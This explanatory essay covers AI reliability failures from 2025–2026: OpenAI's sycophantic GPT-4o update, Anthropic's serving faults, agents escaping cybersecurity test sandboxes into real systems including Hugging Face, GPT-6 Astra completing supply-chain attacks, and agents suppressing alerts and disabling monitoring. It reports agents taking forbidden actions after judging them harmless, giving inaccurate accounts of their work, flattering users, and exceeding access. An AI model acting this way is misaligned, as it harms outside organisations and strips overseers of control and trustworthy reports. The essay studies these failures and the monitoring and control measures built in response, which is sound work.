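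OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the problem to several post-training changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them, so a model trained on their approval can learn to agree with them.

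Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and the results were generally good. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but they were worried about its tone and style, and none of them mentioned sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave the evaluation and A/B results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

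The A/B test was badly suited to catching this problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. This is another example of the weakness of in-distribution validation. Including more users would have made the results more precise without correcting this flaw.

OpenAI calls the release a mistake, but it doesn't report how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. If they nearly always find something odd, holding back every update they doubt would block most releases. The failure to test for sycophancy is clearer, because the company already knew about the risk.

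OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and false statements mostly to track progress. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early.

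The sycophancy came from post-training, and the release process failed to catch it. The model's capability had little to do with the failure. Monitoring after the release kept the episode short, because OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of finishing the rollout and changed the model's system prompt that night.

### Faults in serving an unchanged model

A few months later, Anthropic had a failure that involved no new training. In August and September 2025, some users of its Claude models got worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces this to three faults in the systems that run the models.

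| Fault | Models affected | Began | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4–18 September |
| Stray foreign characters and obvious errors in code | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | By 2 September |
| The most probable token sometimes disappeared | Haiku 3.5, perhaps Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Late August | From 4 September |

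The last fault accidentally blocked models' preferred words, as Kamijo and colleagues did deliberately. An older workaround had hidden the fault until engineers, believing they had fixed the underlying problem, removed the workaround.

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. After engineers made a routine change on 29 August to how they spread requests among servers, the share reached 16% in the worst hour, two days later. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. This share is so high because each user sends many messages. Even at a rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 independent requests would have about a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. In practice, the bad answers came in clusters because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server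 as the first.

This is close to a natural experiment because the same models also ran on outside platforms. The routing fault affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's cloud service, and the other two faults didn't occur on outside platforms. The difference in reliability must therefore come from how Anthropic and its partners ran the models. But Anthropic doesn't report how much worse the affected answers were, so nobody can compare the size of this effect with the benefit of a larger or better-trained model.

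Anthropic checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and tries them on a small group first, but none of this caught the faults. The benchmark scores were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged version could still score well. Such faults may be even harder to detect in a more capable model, because it can reach the right answer despite them. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms, so complaints didn't point to a single cause. Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic opened its investigation only late in the month.

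The company has since developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and it committed to running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also replaced the faulty shortcut for finding the most probable tokens with an exact calculation that is slightly less efficient.

### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, the failures shifted from models' answers to agents' actions, and some happened before any release. Laboratories test whether a model can break into computer systems so that they can decide which safeguards to release it with. These tests are supposed to run in isolated environments with invented targets.

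#### OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of such an environment and broke into some of the company's research systems and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for solutions to their test problems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model, comparable in scale to the company's GPT-5.6 Sol.

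OpenAI ran this test without the safeguards it uses for customers and without its chain-of-thought monitors, programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. In late May, one team had already seen an agent with internet access it shouldn't have had, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand the extent of the problem, and testing resumed. OpenAI's security alerts picked up the activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

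Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concludes from the company's technical report that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to examine the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), so the account of what staff overlooked in May and June is mostly OpenAI's own.

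OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back a larger training run until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place. It now isolates its tests more strictly and requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

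#### Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, in six of which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment. Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

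In the most serious case, it reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, it published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed anything.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It plans to monitor test runs continuously and to check the work of outside test providers more rigorously. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, also reports organisational changes and a temporary halt in training.

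The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in its tests that month. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that 10 runs were involved, most with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and some with GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone.

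### Weak process or greater capability

The evidence for blaming process is strong. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure when it faces the same kind of problem. Running the model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did.

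These comparisons hold the model fixed and change only what surrounds it. But the companies made them after the fact, and OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitoring methods in its investigation. Like Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the comparisons are better evidence about a past failure than about future ones. A laboratory also can't leave every safeguard on, because the purpose of these tests is to find out what a model can do without them, so it has to rely mostly on isolation.

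Capability mattered more at OpenAI than at Anthropic. OpenAI had validated its test environment, and the agents escaped by finding previously unknown flaws. The same environment might have contained a weaker model. Claude didn't need that level of skill, because the connection was open and the real systems it entered had basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. In both cases, a model that couldn't attack computer systems would have done no damage, however careless the testers were.

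Training also contributed to the incident at OpenAI. One model did much more damage than another of comparable scale, so scale can't explain the difference. During a training run that contributed to the research model, the model's attempts to probe the limits of its environment became more frequent, and the training reinforced them. The test made this behavior worse by including problems that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed with each other during the incident were among these 198. An agent that earned nothing for stopping had a reason to keep trying, just as a model that earns nothing for "I don't know" has a reason to guess. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible.

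Anthropic's three models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, continued. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, then reasoned that it was not. The newest, an internal research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped. This fits the idea that more advanced models judge their situation better, but the evidence is only six runs in three scenarios, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions.

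### Newer OpenAI models that exceeded their instructions

By contrast, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the share of runs in which each model completed such an attack.

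| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (smaller set of tests) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

Astra sometimes continued even when its instructions prohibited anything they didn't list. In some runs it concluded that an action was not permitted but took it anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation.

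The figures depend on both how often a model attempts attacks and how capable it is of completing them. If two models tried equally often, the more capable one would still complete more attacks. Comparing the rates of attempts would show whether Astra was more inclined to break the rules or just better at completing attacks.

Astra did better in another simulation, with 34 severe flags in 54,218 tasks compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket. Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did but received fewer flags for misconduct overall. A model can therefore behave better than another across a large set of tasks and still behave worse on a difficult one where breaking the rules would help. OpenAI also reports that new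 training methods made Astra much more resistant than Sol to users who try to talk it out of its safety rules. This resistance and staying within a task's limits are different parts of reliability, and either can improve without the other.

In late September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor model it had planned to launch in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a model that had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside services when that could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, including inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

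Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less likely to give up on a hard task, but the persistence that helps an agent finish its work can also lead it to exceed a limit. This is a good counterexample to the claim that reliability simply follows capability. It doesn't show that capability caused the decline, because OpenAI changed the training between the two versions and was still looking for the cause.

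In 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. In 2026 it withheld a more capable model because of how the model behaved, as it had promised to do after the sycophancy episode. However, the evidence was much stronger in 2026 and OpenAI was under far more public pressure, so the new release rules may not fully explain the decision.

### Incidents without a denominator

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges that the Hugging Face attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and that it was one of 80 known incidents (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes both claims). OpenAI replied that every major laboratory has found the same problem. No court has ruled on the allegations. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged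 Safety Failures*, the 80 incidents are occasions on which OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents during testing, not confirmed attacks.

The public count of eighty incidents doesn't include the number of test runs. Eighty incidents would be alarming in ten thousand runs but much less so in a hundred million. Without the number of runs, readers can't tell whether OpenAI's agents are less reliable than another company's, or whether they are getting worse. The crash counts for Cruise and Waymo had the same problem.

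Where rates can be calculated, they are hard to compare. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are about 0.004%, while AISI's 10 in 122 are about 8%, roughly 2,000 times the rate. Most of that gap probably comes from differences between the tests. Anthropic's total covers every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and that access may have been properly closed in most of them. AISI's figure covers two challenges in which agents were demonstrably acting on the live internet.

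The number of reported incidents also depends on how hard a company looks for them. Anthropic found its cases only by searching old records, and would otherwise have reported none. A company that monitors carefully may therefore appear to have more failures than one that does not. To make the counts comparable, laboratories would have to publish how many runs they monitored, with which models, and with which safeguards on.

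### New controls and their results so far

OpenAI caught a later failure much sooner. On 20 September 2026, a research model that was supposed to train offline contacted an outside chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. In the earlier incident, almost two months passed between the first sign of unauthorised internet access and the investigation. Two and a half hours is still far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had set for its most severe alerts, though it isn't clear whether this alert was one of them.

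Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two cases. In one, agents gathering data from the Department of Education found and used access keys. In the other, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. Neither case appears to have exposed private information. OpenAI paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months.

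OpenAI's training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l’AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti*, the models now train on an offline imitation of the internet with its own search index and copies of web pages, and Anthropic has also moved its training offline. This protects outsiders but doesn't make the models behave better on the real internet, where customers will use them. It also adds a distribution shift, because the models move from the imitation to the real internet on release. In the July disclosures, Claude mistook real systems for simulated ones, and a model that has trained only on a simulated internet could plausibly make that mistake more often.

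OpenAI has also built a central system, called Control Room, that can stop any research run within 35 seconds of a person or the monitoring model deciding to intervene. Its benefit therefore depends on the monitor noticing the problem. If Control Room fails, all requests to the models stop. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that every job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification. This requirement resembles the safety cases used for driverless cars, but it applies during research, before there is a product to release.

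Monitoring may get harder as models improve. AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes two examples from Bonta's complaint. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. If that holds generally, a laboratory has to keep improving its process to stay as safe as it was.

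The other main remedy is outside evaluation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI applies after training, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. The evaluators will have access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, far more than METR and Redwood could cover in a one-week review in July. They have not yet reported their findings.
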